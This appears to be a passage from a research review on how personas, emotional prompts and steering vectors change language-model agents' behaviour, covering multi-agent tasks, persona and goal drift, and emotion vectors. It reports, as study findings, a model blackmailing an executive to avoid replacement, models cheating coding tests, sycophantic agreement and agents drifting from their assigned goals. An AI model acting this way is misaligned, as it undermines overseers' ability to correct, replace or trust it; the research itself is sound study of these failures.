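Only GPT-4o fits this account well. Its milestones fell by 13% in coding and 67% in research. Grok-3 lost 24% in coding and 31% in research, so the code gave it little protection. Claude lost nothing in either, so its results can't show whether code protects against a loss. DeepSeek lost 18% in coding and 40% in research, but elsewhere the paper gives its coding baseline as 12.1 instead of 10.7, which would make the coding loss 27%.

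The coding results are also imprecise. For GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on coding milestones runs from a slight improvement (d = −0.35) to a very large loss (d = 1.46). That range includes the loss found in research (d = 1.41), so an equally large loss in coding remains possible. Claude's coding teams reached 17.5 milestones with an agreeable persona and 12.1 without one, but even that difference was not statistically significant.

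The milestones also don't show whether the code works, because the judge can mark one as reached without running anything. Keluskar and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the finished code from 1 to 5, and the disagreeable teams did no worse. But most of the ratings were already near the bottom of the scale. GPT-4o's teams scored 1.0 for quality without any persona, so their scores couldn't go any lower.

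A pilot experiment by Keluskar and colleagues, which put one disagreeable agent in an otherwise ordinary team, is even harder to reconcile with this account. When the disagreeable agent was the second of the three coding agents, whose job is to revise the first one's work, Grok-3's milestones fell from 14.2 to 7.1 and DeepSeek's from 12.1 to 5.3. Both did worse than teams in which every agent was disagreeable. When the disagreeable agent was first, Grok-3 reached 12.3 and DeepSeek 9.2. If the rules of code guaranteed the result, the disagreeable agent's position would not matter so much.

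Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026), in *Agents with Feelings?*, evaluated code more strictly by running it. Teams of a planner, an implementer and a reviewer worked on 282 programming problems, and a solution counted only if it passed every test, including tests the agents never saw. The models were small and open, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen2.5-32B. Each team received one of 54 profiles that combined personality traits with an emotion.

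The best and worst of the 54 profiles differed by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Comparing only the extremes exaggerates the typical effect, and the best profile for one model was usually not the best for another. In a more reliable analysis of all the profiles together, anger lowered the odds of solving a problem to 0.79 times the odds with happiness, and fear to 0.84 times. If a happy team would solve a problem half the time, an angry team would solve it 44% of the time and a fearful team 46%.

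Formal constraints may therefore shrink the effect of a persona, but they don't remove it. This may be partly because the rules of code don't determine when a team should stop revising. Reviewers with the fear profile had about four times the odds of asking for a revision. In 13.0% of cases, they asked for one even though the code already passed every test, compared with 4.3% for happiness. Ding and colleagues didn't test agreeableness, so their results bear on the general account but not on that trait.

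### Unkind or merely blunt

The disagreeable prompt combines a trait with a string of insults. To separate the two, Keluskar and colleagues wrote a neutral version, which described the agents as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. These are the research milestones with each prompt:

| Model | No persona | Neutral wording | Original wording |
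|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 17.0 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.8 |

GPT-4o's loss was the best example of a persona damaging an open-ended task. The neutral version removed most of that loss but made hardly any difference for Grok-3 and DeepSeek. Keluskar and colleagues conclude that the harsh adjectives amplify the effect in some models but don't create all of it. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), a later study of how agents choose partners, cites this result as its reason for giving each personality one strength and one caveat.

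The two prompts differ in more than politeness. "Uncooperative" describes how an agent should behave in a team, and the neutral version leaves it out. GPT-4o may have recovered because it was no longer prompted to be uncooperative. Keeping "uncooperative" and removing only "unkind", "cold" and "harsh" would test this.

The results with the neutral prompt also cast doubt on the idea that personas affect results by changing how the team talks. Grok-3's coding teams had a φ of 0.44 both with the neutral prompt and without a persona, but they reached 11.9 milestones with the neutral prompt and 14.2 without a persona. That difference may be noise, but φ was also only weakly correlated with milestones across all coding runs (−0.19).

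### A persona that rules out the deal

In bargaining, the persona conflicts directly with the goal. A deal needs one side to accept the other's offer, but the prompt made both sides selfish, distrustful and uncooperative, so it is no surprise that deals almost disappeared. The result is little evidence of whether bargaining is an "unstructured" task. The agents use fixed commands to make an offer, accept one or end the talks, so their output is at least as regulated as a program, though the rules don't determine what they decide.

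Keluskar and colleagues tested whether the disagreeable persona was equivalent to an order to refuse by giving other agents that order. GPT-4o's disagreeable agents changed their opening offer in 90% of runs, nearly as often as agents without a persona (95%), while agents given the order did so in 63%. In Claude, the figures were 36% with the persona and 0% with the order. This suggests that the disagreeable agents were still bargaining, even though they almost never reached a deal. The persona therefore differs from an explicit order to refuse, but the word "uncooperative" could still act as a weaker instruction of the same kind.

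The neutral wording is a fairer test because it doesn't mention cooperation or selfishness. It still lowered the deal rate from 37% to 16% in GPT-4o, from 31% to 10% in Claude and from 18% to 7% in DeepSeek. An agreeable persona raised the rate to 71%, 60% and 26%, respectively. Personas can therefore raise or lower the deal rate without an insult in the prompt. Whether a lower rate is a worse result depends on the prices, since a buyer who declines to buy a $50 remote control may have done well.

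In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) compared a dispute over a refund with a cooperative task in which two agents rank artworks to save from a fire. Agreeable buyers gave up more than 40% of the refund by the end, while disagreeable buyers gave up less than 10% for most of the conversation. Agreement rose from 0% to 20% in the dispute and from 70% to 90% in the ranking task. The agreement rates are all multiples of 10%, so each may be based on as few as ten conversations.

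### Choices that the task leaves open

The two main studies suggest that a persona changes the result when it bears on a choice the task leaves open and nothing later in the task corrects that choice. This explanation fits them better than one based on the form of the output. Such choices include whether to accept an offer and whether to question one more witness before the turns run out. In coding, a failed test can send a bad solution back for repair, but the model still has to decide when to stop revising. A story also matters because it suggests an answer where the rules don't supply one.

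This account was put together after the results were known, and it doesn't explain why Claude's research teams were unaffected. But it is easy to test by having the same agents write the same program with and without access to test results. If the account is right, the persona should matter more when they don't have access.

*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides an independent check with newer models. It simulates a hospital department in which seven agents discuss 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. Every run used the same case reports and risk assessments, and only the personas of the chair, who makes the decision alone, and the chair's deputy changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro played both roles.

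Without a persona, the chair decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs. An autocratic chair did so in 93% and an anxious, avoidant one in 2%. These personas contained rules, such as deciding quickly, that nearly dictated the choice, so Bai and colleagues also wrote versions that described only character, without mentioning treatment, tests or how to run the meeting. With these versions, the autocratic chair decided to operate immediately in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant one in 15%. Describing only character can evidently have a large effect if the decision is close and the agent makes it alone.

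In many of these cases, it was uncertain whether to operate now or order more tests. There was much less doubt about whether the patient would eventually need surgery, and the personas had little influence on that decision. The chair planned surgery, now or later, in every run with a character description and in at least 88% of runs with rules. The avoidant chair had a rule to prefer treatment without an operation, but it chose that in only 3% of runs and ordered more tests in nearly all the others.

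## Whether the effect lasts over repeated decisions and long conversations

The hospital chair made one decision per case, so the persona had little time to fade. When an agent trades shares or tutors a student for an hour, new results and messages accumulate, and the prompt that set its mood or character becomes a smaller part of the text it reads. Researchers have tracked an emotion over a long card game, personas over more than 100 exchanges, and goals over dozens of trading quarters.

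### Four decks of cards

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. These are the payoffs in the standard version:

| Deck | Win per card | Penalties | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent | −$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare but very large | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent but small | +$250 |
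| D | $50 | Rare | +$250 |

The player has to learn during the game that the decks with the bigger wins lose money. The net score is the number of cards drawn from the good decks (C and D) minus the number from the bad decks (A and B), so 12 good cards and 8 bad ones give a net score of +4. Replacing one bad card with a good one raises the score by 2. In a human study that Ho and colleagues modeled theirs on, happy people improved sharply early in the game, while sad people improved more gradually.

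Ho and colleagues had each model describe an imagined scene in about 100 words without naming the emotion. In one anger scene, a friend loses a job to someone who has never contributed anything. The researchers then put the scene in the conversation as the model's own answer to "How are you feeling right now?" The model next received the rules, which included an instruction to finish with as many points as possible.

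For the check, models rated the scenes for valence (pleasantness) from −1 to +1 and for arousal from 0 to 1. Ho and colleagues then measured how far each emotion's scenes lay from a neutral but moderately aroused state (valence 0, arousal 0.5). Anger scenes were on average 0.76 away, as far as a scene rated −0.7 for valence and 0.8 for arousal would be. Sadness scenes were closer, at 0.52. Three people who read 80 of the scenes identified the intended emotion about 95% of the time.

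The scenes were therefore clearly emotional, but the check is weaker evidence about the models. The rating prompt specified the emotion expressed in the text, "not your own emotion", so a model could pass by correctly identifying the anger in a story.

Four small open models played the game with three agent designs. The Query agent sees a list of all past results before each choice. The ReAct agent also writes a short piece of reasoning before choosing. The Reflexion agent keeps a brief memory of lessons and updates it from the last three rounds. Its learning curve was the closest to that of people. Each combination of model and design had 18 runs per emotion, and every run with an anger scene was paired with a neutral run that used the same payoffs and deck order.

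### Anger made little difference on average

These are the average net scores over the first 40 rounds, without a scene and then with an anger scene:

| Model | Query | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 9.2 → 9.2 | 1.9 → 3.6 | 7.7 → 7.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −5.0 → −5.8 | 4.8 → 1.3 | 5.1 → 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.1 → −11.7 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 1.8 → 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.0 → −8.3 | −2.7 → −6.7 | 5.0 → 0.2 |

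None of these 12 differences was statistically significant. Ho and colleagues also tested the two 20-round blocks and the profit separately, for a total of 48 comparisons. Two were significant, both for Qwen3-4B with ReAct, and chance alone would produce two or three.

Anger did change some early choices. With the Query design, both Qwen models tried fewer decks in the first ten rounds (d = −0.85 and −0.87), while GPT-oss-20b and Llama tried slightly more. Qwen2.5-7B also settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, where settling means first picking the same deck three times in a row. That result (p = 0.0003) would remain significant after correcting for all 12 combinations. The same combination had the largest fall in net score, so it may have settled on bad decks. But Qwen3-4B also explored less, and its score hardly changed.

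The evidence on penalties comes mainly from GPT-oss-20b with Reflexion. If it had mostly drawn from bad decks in the first 20 rounds, it recovered less in the next 20 with the anger scene than without it. To study this further, Ho and colleagues fitted a model of its choices in which

P(deck) ∝ e^(βμ + γσ)

Here μ is the deck's average result so far and σ is the uncertainty about that average, which shrinks as the player draws more cards from the deck. Suppose one deck has averaged +$25 and another −$25, with equal uncertainty. The player picks the better deck 2.7 times as often as the worse one when β = 0.02, but only 1.6 times as often when β = 0.01. In the third block of ten rounds, β was lower with anger, so past wins and losses had less influence on the player's choices.

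Ho and colleagues looked for these effects after finding no general effect, and the link with a bad start was significant in only one of the four models. These findings are better treated as ideas to test in a new experiment than as established effects of anger.

### Why the average effect was so small

The effect of anger showed no sign of fading over the first 40 rounds. Averaged over the 12 combinations, anger lowered the net score by 0.5 points in the first 20 rounds and by 1.5 in the next 20. If feedback outweighs a single scene, which is one possible explanation, the effect should instead be largest at the beginning. But both differences are small enough to be noise, and anger can't have much effect in the first 20 rounds on a player who hasn't yet discovered which decks are bad.

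The models' limited ability is a more convincing explanation, because an emotion can't disrupt learning if the model isn't learning in the first place. In five of the 12 combinations, the neutral score after 40 rounds was zero or negative, so the model had not learned to prefer the good decks. Qwen2.5-7B with ReAct had a net score and a profit of exactly zero in every neutral run, as it would if it drew from A, B, C and D in turn.

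The number of runs also limits how small an effect the experiment can reliably detect. Ho and colleagues calculated how large an effect had to be for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For the Reflexion agents, it was 6 to 8 points in a 20-round block, which means anger would have to change three or four of the 20 choices. For the Query agents, it was about two choices.

The tests could therefore have missed effects of one or two choices, and Llama may be an example. Its net score fell by 4 to 5 points with all three agent designs, with p-values of about 0.15 each. If the three sets of runs were independent, results that consistent would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because Llama was picked out after the results were seen, but it is a reason to test Llama with more runs. GPT-oss-20b, the largest model and the best learner,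 showed no such drop.

Finally, an imagined scene may be a weaker prompt than a direct instruction. The fear prompt that stopped Qwen3-4B from gambling was an instruction to pretend to feel the emotion, whereas the scene only suggested one. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that written scenes changed GPT-3.5's exploration, but in games of ten pulls and with anxiety instead of anger. Repeating the card game with a direct anger prompt would show how much the kind of prompt matters.

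### How researchers measure persona drift

A persona can fade during a conversation even when there are no wins or losses to learn from. Researchers measure this by comparing the model's behaviour at different points in the conversation, but they differ in what they compare.

*SPASM* (2026) repeats the same questions at set turns, for example about the character's motives. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its distance from the first answer. This is easy to automate but relies on the model's own account of its persona. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which models still described their persona correctly when asked, even though it had faded from their ordinary conversation.

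Leins and colleagues therefore rated the conversation itself. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each speaker. After every four turns, four models rated 18 symptoms in the latest exchange from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54.

Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 after four turns to 7.6 after 28. The fitted decline after turn 8 was 2.4 points per four turns, or about 12 points in all, so roughly 8 of the 20 points were lost between turns 4 and 8. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier example of such early drift, a 2024 study in which copies of LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to each other.

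Scores may fall partly because the conversation moves on. The judges saw only the latest four turns, and a student who has already described losing the homework has little reason to describe it again. Even a real student with ADHD might score lower in the fifth exchange than in the first. Ratings of human conversations of the same length would show how much of the decline is normal.

### Character interviews and ordinary requests

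In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 families play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character about its life, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon. The researchers then cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut, so that only the preceding conversation differed.

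The persona lasted much longer in the interviews than with ordinary requests. In the interviews, ratings of its knowledge, style and consistency became significantly worse only in the final rounds, while with ordinary requests they were worse from round 7 and never recovered. Each ordinary request adds a small competing goal, because the model can do the task well, such as writing a good recipe, without sounding like a vampire. Larger models lost less of the persona, but the loss was still significant in the largest ones.

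As the persona faded, the replies became more like those of the same model without a persona, rather than random, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41%. This made some replies safer. In an early test, Gemma-3-27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about hurting someone, but it refused the same question after 102 rounds of interview.

The default persona can also drift. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that coding and other practical tasks kept three open models close to their usual Assistant character, while emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own nature drew them away from it.

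### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift reaches a stable level instead of growing without limit. They had small open models play customers with a goal, such as changing a flight, and compared each model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1. If D is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, they fit

change in D = a + bD

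When b is negative, D settles at −a/b. For example, if a = 4 and b = −0.2, D settles at 20. If D is at 10, it rises by 2 on the next turn, and if it is at 30, it falls by 2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7.

This is weak evidence about long conversations. The experiments covered only about ten turns, whereas in the study by Leins and colleagues the ADHD score was still falling at turn 28. Random noise also produces a negative b, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. Llama also differs from GPT-4.1 in ways unrelated to forgetting a goal.

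Reminders helped there too. Repeating the full persona three to five times slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona slowed it by 22% to 27%. Giving reminders only after the score had fallen worked no better overall than giving them on a fixed schedule.

The most effective method used another model to compare the latest ratings with the first ones and write a specific instruction, such as to show more restlessness. This slowed the decline by 87%, and the final score was 18.9. But the instructions were based on the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated, so the model was partly being told how to do well on the test. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a stable character isn't necessarily realistic.

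### Goal drift in a trading simulation

An agent can also drift away from a goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had models manage a portfolio for a fictional firm. They instructed each model, in the system prompt, either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Every stock was good for one goal and bad for the other, so an agent couldn't serve both.

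Over 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score is how much the share of the budget invested in the right stocks falls under this pressure. An agent that invests 80% of its budget in them without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit, scoring above 0.9. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. Similarly, models in the climate game often made the green choice even when it paid less. A manager whose stakeholders keep asking for cleaner investments might also reasonably conclude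 that the firm's priorities have changed.

Firmer wording removed most of this drift. The agent was told that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore emissions, or was given the equivalent instructions for the opposite goal.

In a harder test, the agent first pursued profit for 2 to 64 quarters as a step towards its real goal of low emissions, then had to switch to that goal. Despite the firm wording, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of chasing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest version it often failed to sell the ones it already had. When asked for their goal at the end, the models generally gave answers that matched their behaviour. GPT-4o mini usually named a goal that had drifted, and Claude never did.

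### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They told the agents even more explicitly to maximise profit. The newer models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini still drifted under the same conditions, so the wording alone can't explain the improvement.

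The researchers then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. The system prompt still gave the original goal, but the conversation was now full of decisions that violated it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini in reasoning mode usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini fully returned to it. Every run continued the same GPT-4o mini transcript, so a different transcript could change the ranking.

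Some of this drift may be a misunderstanding. The score here was

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

so an agent that puts 60% in the right stocks and leaves the rest in cash scores 0.2, the same as one that puts 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones. In a version with a change of goal, several models spent new money correctly but kept the stocks they had inherited. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

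Menon and colleagues also tested whether models drift less if they strongly prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. To measure this priority, they placed a user message with the opposite goal directly after the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had readily inherited drift from GPT-4o mini. The Gemini models mostly followed the user's message, yet they resisted drift better than Qwen in several other tests.

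A model's ability to keep its goal when a user orders it to change seems to be separate from its ability to keep that goal after reading a transcript full of contrary decisions. The model may accept the order as a legitimate request, whereas the transcript contains no request to change.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt itself after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while Claude in reasoning mode usually switched to the new one. The first two were influenced more by their own earlier decisions than by the current instruction.

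Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite messages and deaths that gave them reason to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think the drift was weaker because sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio, but they ran only five simulations per condition.

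### Stated once or repeated

A system prompt usually stays in the context, the text that the model reads before each reply, so it is still there when the model drifts from it. Even the longest dialogues used by Luz de Araujo and colleagues fitted within the models' context limits. But the amount of other text around the instruction grows. In the card game, the Query agent's record of each round is about ten words long, so after ten rounds the full record is about as long as the emotional scene, and after 100 rounds it is about ten times as long.

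Arike and colleagues tested whether length alone causes drift by replacing the profit-seeking quarters with one repeated token, keeping the total length the same. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. In another test, they deleted the history but left the agent with the same portfolio, and drift no longer increased with the number of earlier quarters. The examples of the agent pursuing profit therefore seem to matter more than the distance from the system prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues likewise found that ordinary requests weakened a persona more than interviews of the same length.

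Language models tend to continue the behaviour in the text they are given, so once a few replies have departed from the persona, they act as examples for the next one. Repeating the instruction before every reply can help counter this, because it keeps the instruction among the most recent text.

In the ADHD study, the benefit of a single reminder can be brief. The software removed each reminder from the context after one reply. When the researchers repeated the full persona, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points by the next rating. Between ratings without a reminder, it fell by 5.2, though this figure includes the steep drop at the start. At the sixth rating, the score was 4.6 points higher with five repetitions than with three, but only the five-repetition schedule had a reminder just before that rating. At the last rating, which followed a reminder on both schedules, the difference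 was 0.3 points.

The risk personas used by Okada and colleagues still separated the players clearly over 120 rounds, while the anger scene used by Ho and colleagues hardly affected the card game. Repetition may help explain the difference, because Okada and colleagues repeated the persona before every decision and Ho and colleagues presented the scene once. The experiments also used different models, and their prompts differed in how directly they mentioned risk. Showing the same anger scene once in some games and before every card in others would isolate the effect of repetition.

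## What happens inside the model

Ho and colleagues found that an anger scene hardly changed how the model played the card game, but they couldn't tell whether anything resembling anger was still active in the model by the fortieth card. Finding out requires measuring the model's activations. In 2026, several research groups measured activations related to emotions and personas, then altered them to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

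### From stories to a vector

A concept vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to an idea, such as desperation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built one in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words.

The researchers first had the model write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged the results across all 1,200 stories for that emotion to get a single list of numbers. Much of that list reflects what all the stories share, such as having characters, so they subtracted the average across emotions. Finally, they removed the main directions in which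 activations also vary in unemotional text.

Suppose a model represented each token with only three numbers. If the stories about desperation average (5, 2, 7) and the stories for all emotions average (3, 2, 4), the difference is (2, 0, 3). If the third number also varies widely in neutral text, it probably has little to do with emotion. Removing it leaves the vector (2, 0, 0).

Researchers can measure how active an emotion vector is by how far a new activation points in its direction. In one test, researchers varied only the number of milligrams in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors therefore respond to what a situation means, not just to emotional words.

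### Testing for a causal effect

A vector may be active during a behaviour without helping to cause it. Activation steering can test whether the vector has a causal effect, because steering changes the model's activations while leaving the text unchanged.

Sofroniew and colleagues first tried this on the model's preferences. They had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted its choices to Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

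They then added a vector while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, adding a vector to one of them would make the model choose it 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile".

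These effects are large, but so was the added vector, at half the typical size of the activations. It was added only to the words describing certain activities, so it may have made those activities seem better or worse without changing anything like the model's mood. An emotional prompt comes before both options and doesn't single out either one.

### Blackmail and cheating

The blackmail test is closer to a test of mood, because the options are not labelled in advance. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. In an article with the same title as the paper, Anthropic (2026) reports that an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does.

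*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%. Anger had a less regular effect. A moderate amount increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, so a negative emotion can make blackmail less likely.

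In the coding tasks, the model could not meet every requirement honestly, but it could pass the tests by cheating. In one example, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut, and dropped once the shortcut passed the tests. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating across the tasks, while adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

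The tone of the output did not reliably reveal the change. When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model cheated more often, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. The reverse happened in the lumber company experiment, where messages were frustrated but actions changed little. If prompts can have the same hidden effect, a manipulation check that looks for emotional language would miss it.

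However, activating "calm", like activating "happy" and "loving", led the model to agree with users when it shouldn't have, according to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions*.

Similar vectors work in other models. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports that Gemma 3 12B blackmailed an executive in about two-thirds of runs on one prompt, and that steering along a "desperate versus calm" direction could increase or decrease the behaviour. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering changed behaviour even in a model with 124 million parameters.

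### How long the representation lasts

Sofroniew and colleagues describe their emotion vectors as "local", meaning that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage or the text about to follow, rather than a lasting state of the assistant. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors track the widow's emotions and may return to tracking the assistant's own when the story ends.

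Earlier emotion can still carry over. In one test, a user said that a marriage had been going either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the model's later layers, the "happy" vector stayed more active in the "really good" version throughout the description. The difference was especially large just before the assistant's reply, where the emotion is relevant to what the model writes next. The earlier emotion remains available because the model draws on all the previous text when it processes each token.

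This may explain why the effect of an emotional prompt can fade while the prompt is still in the context. A scene about a friend's lost job has little bearing on the list of wins and losses in the card game, so the model may not have drawn on it. Nobody has measured the vectors during that game. Tracking the "angry" vector over 100 cards would show whether it fades or stays active without affecting the choices.

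In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), steering left a trace that influenced a later choice. Seven open models first wrote short passages, without steering, about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then ran each model's finished text through that model again, adding a positive or negative vector only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

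The visible text was the same in every condition. Only the cache differed, the stored results of earlier computation that a model uses when it generates the next token. Berg and Kaiser measured the preference as

m = ln P(steered zone) − ln P(other zone)

and subtracted the value of m for the same text without steering. If the model is indifferent without steering, m is 0. If it chooses the steered zone 60% of the time after positive steering, m is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and all of that comes from the cache.

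In five of the seven models, positive steering made the zone more attractive and negative steering made it less so. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed no robust effect. The five models seem to have attached the value to the zone, since the effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit and extended to predictions about what a third person would choose. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models stayed in a good or bad mood.

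If emotional prompts work similarly, an angry passage about deck A should influence the card game more than one about a friend's job. Comparing the two would test whether an emotion lasts longer when it concerns one of the options.

### Valence, arousal and dominance

An emotion such as "desperate" combines several qualities. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along scales of valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). Each scale runs from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral.

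They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared prompts with the same task but different emotion labels, kept the features that consistently changed, and added them to the model's activations during the tasks.

The best setting was usually a moderate one. This table gives the best setting on each scale and the relative improvement over neutral:

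| Outcome | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on logic, maths and coding | Positive: 3.4% | +3: 4.7% | Depends on difficulty: up to 14.5% |
| Avoiding unsafe answers | −3: 52.7% | −3: 21.7% | +6: 68.3% |
| Success of a multi-step agent | −3: 16.0% | +3: 16.7% | +3: 28.0% |

Success generally rose and then fell as the steering moved from one end of a scale to the other. Mildly positive valence helped with single questions, but the agent, which had to plan, check and carry out several steps, did better with mildly negative valence.

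Sun and colleagues compared the neutral setting with the best of several others, which produces some apparent improvement even if the differences are random. The large gain in safety at high dominance also has a drawback, because the model often gave a generic reply that it could not answer.

An inverted U isn't necessarily caused by emotion, since any strong disturbance can damage a model's reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested this by steering randomly chosen features on the logic questions. Across the valence settings, the gap between the best and worst success rates was 34.1% of the average with the emotion features and 3.4% with the random ones. This is stronger evidence that emotion matters than Lin and colleagues got from their comparison with random vectors. A stronger control would use features that matter for writing but not for emotion, such as formality.

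Steering can also change behaviour by favouring certain words. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related study in which arousal steering changed how often Llama and Qwen models refused requests. Words typical of refusals tend to be unpleasant and low in arousal, so steering towards those qualities could make a refusal more likely without affecting any judgment about risk.

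### Whether a persona changes preferences

A persona could change a model's preferences or leave them alone and change only how the model presents its choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. They gave each task a score based on those choices and fitted a vector w that predicts the score from the activations x:

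predicted score = w·x + b

For tasks it had not seen, the predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

Gilg and colleagues then gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the cruel "Damien Kross". The personas changed its choices a great deal. The correlation between their task scores and the default assistant's ranged from −0.15, for Kross, to only 0.45. But the prompts came close to listing each persona's favoured tasks. The mathematician, for example, has "no patience" for creative writing.

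The vector fitted to the default assistant still predicted Kross's choices, with a correlation of 0.24, even though Kross's preferences tended slightly in the opposite direction from the assistant's. As Gemma processed them, replies to harmful requests scored 4.5 points lower on the vector than replies to harmless ones by default, but 1.2 points higher with the Kross prompt. A text-embedding model fitted to the same scores did not show this reversal. Kross and the assistant therefore seem to share part of a signal for "a good option here", while the persona changes which options activate it.

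The default assistant chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which task had the vector added and which had it subtracted. Averaged over the six personas, the rates were about 5% and 95%. Steering could make even Kross choose a helpful task, which suggests that the vector represents more than obedience to the persona prompt.

The evidence is weaker for Qwen, the larger model. The Kross prompt shrank the gap between harmful and harmless requests but did not reverse it, and steering with the vector did not control the choices. In a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic, the default vector predicted almost nothing. A persona created by training may therefore work differently from one created by a prompt.

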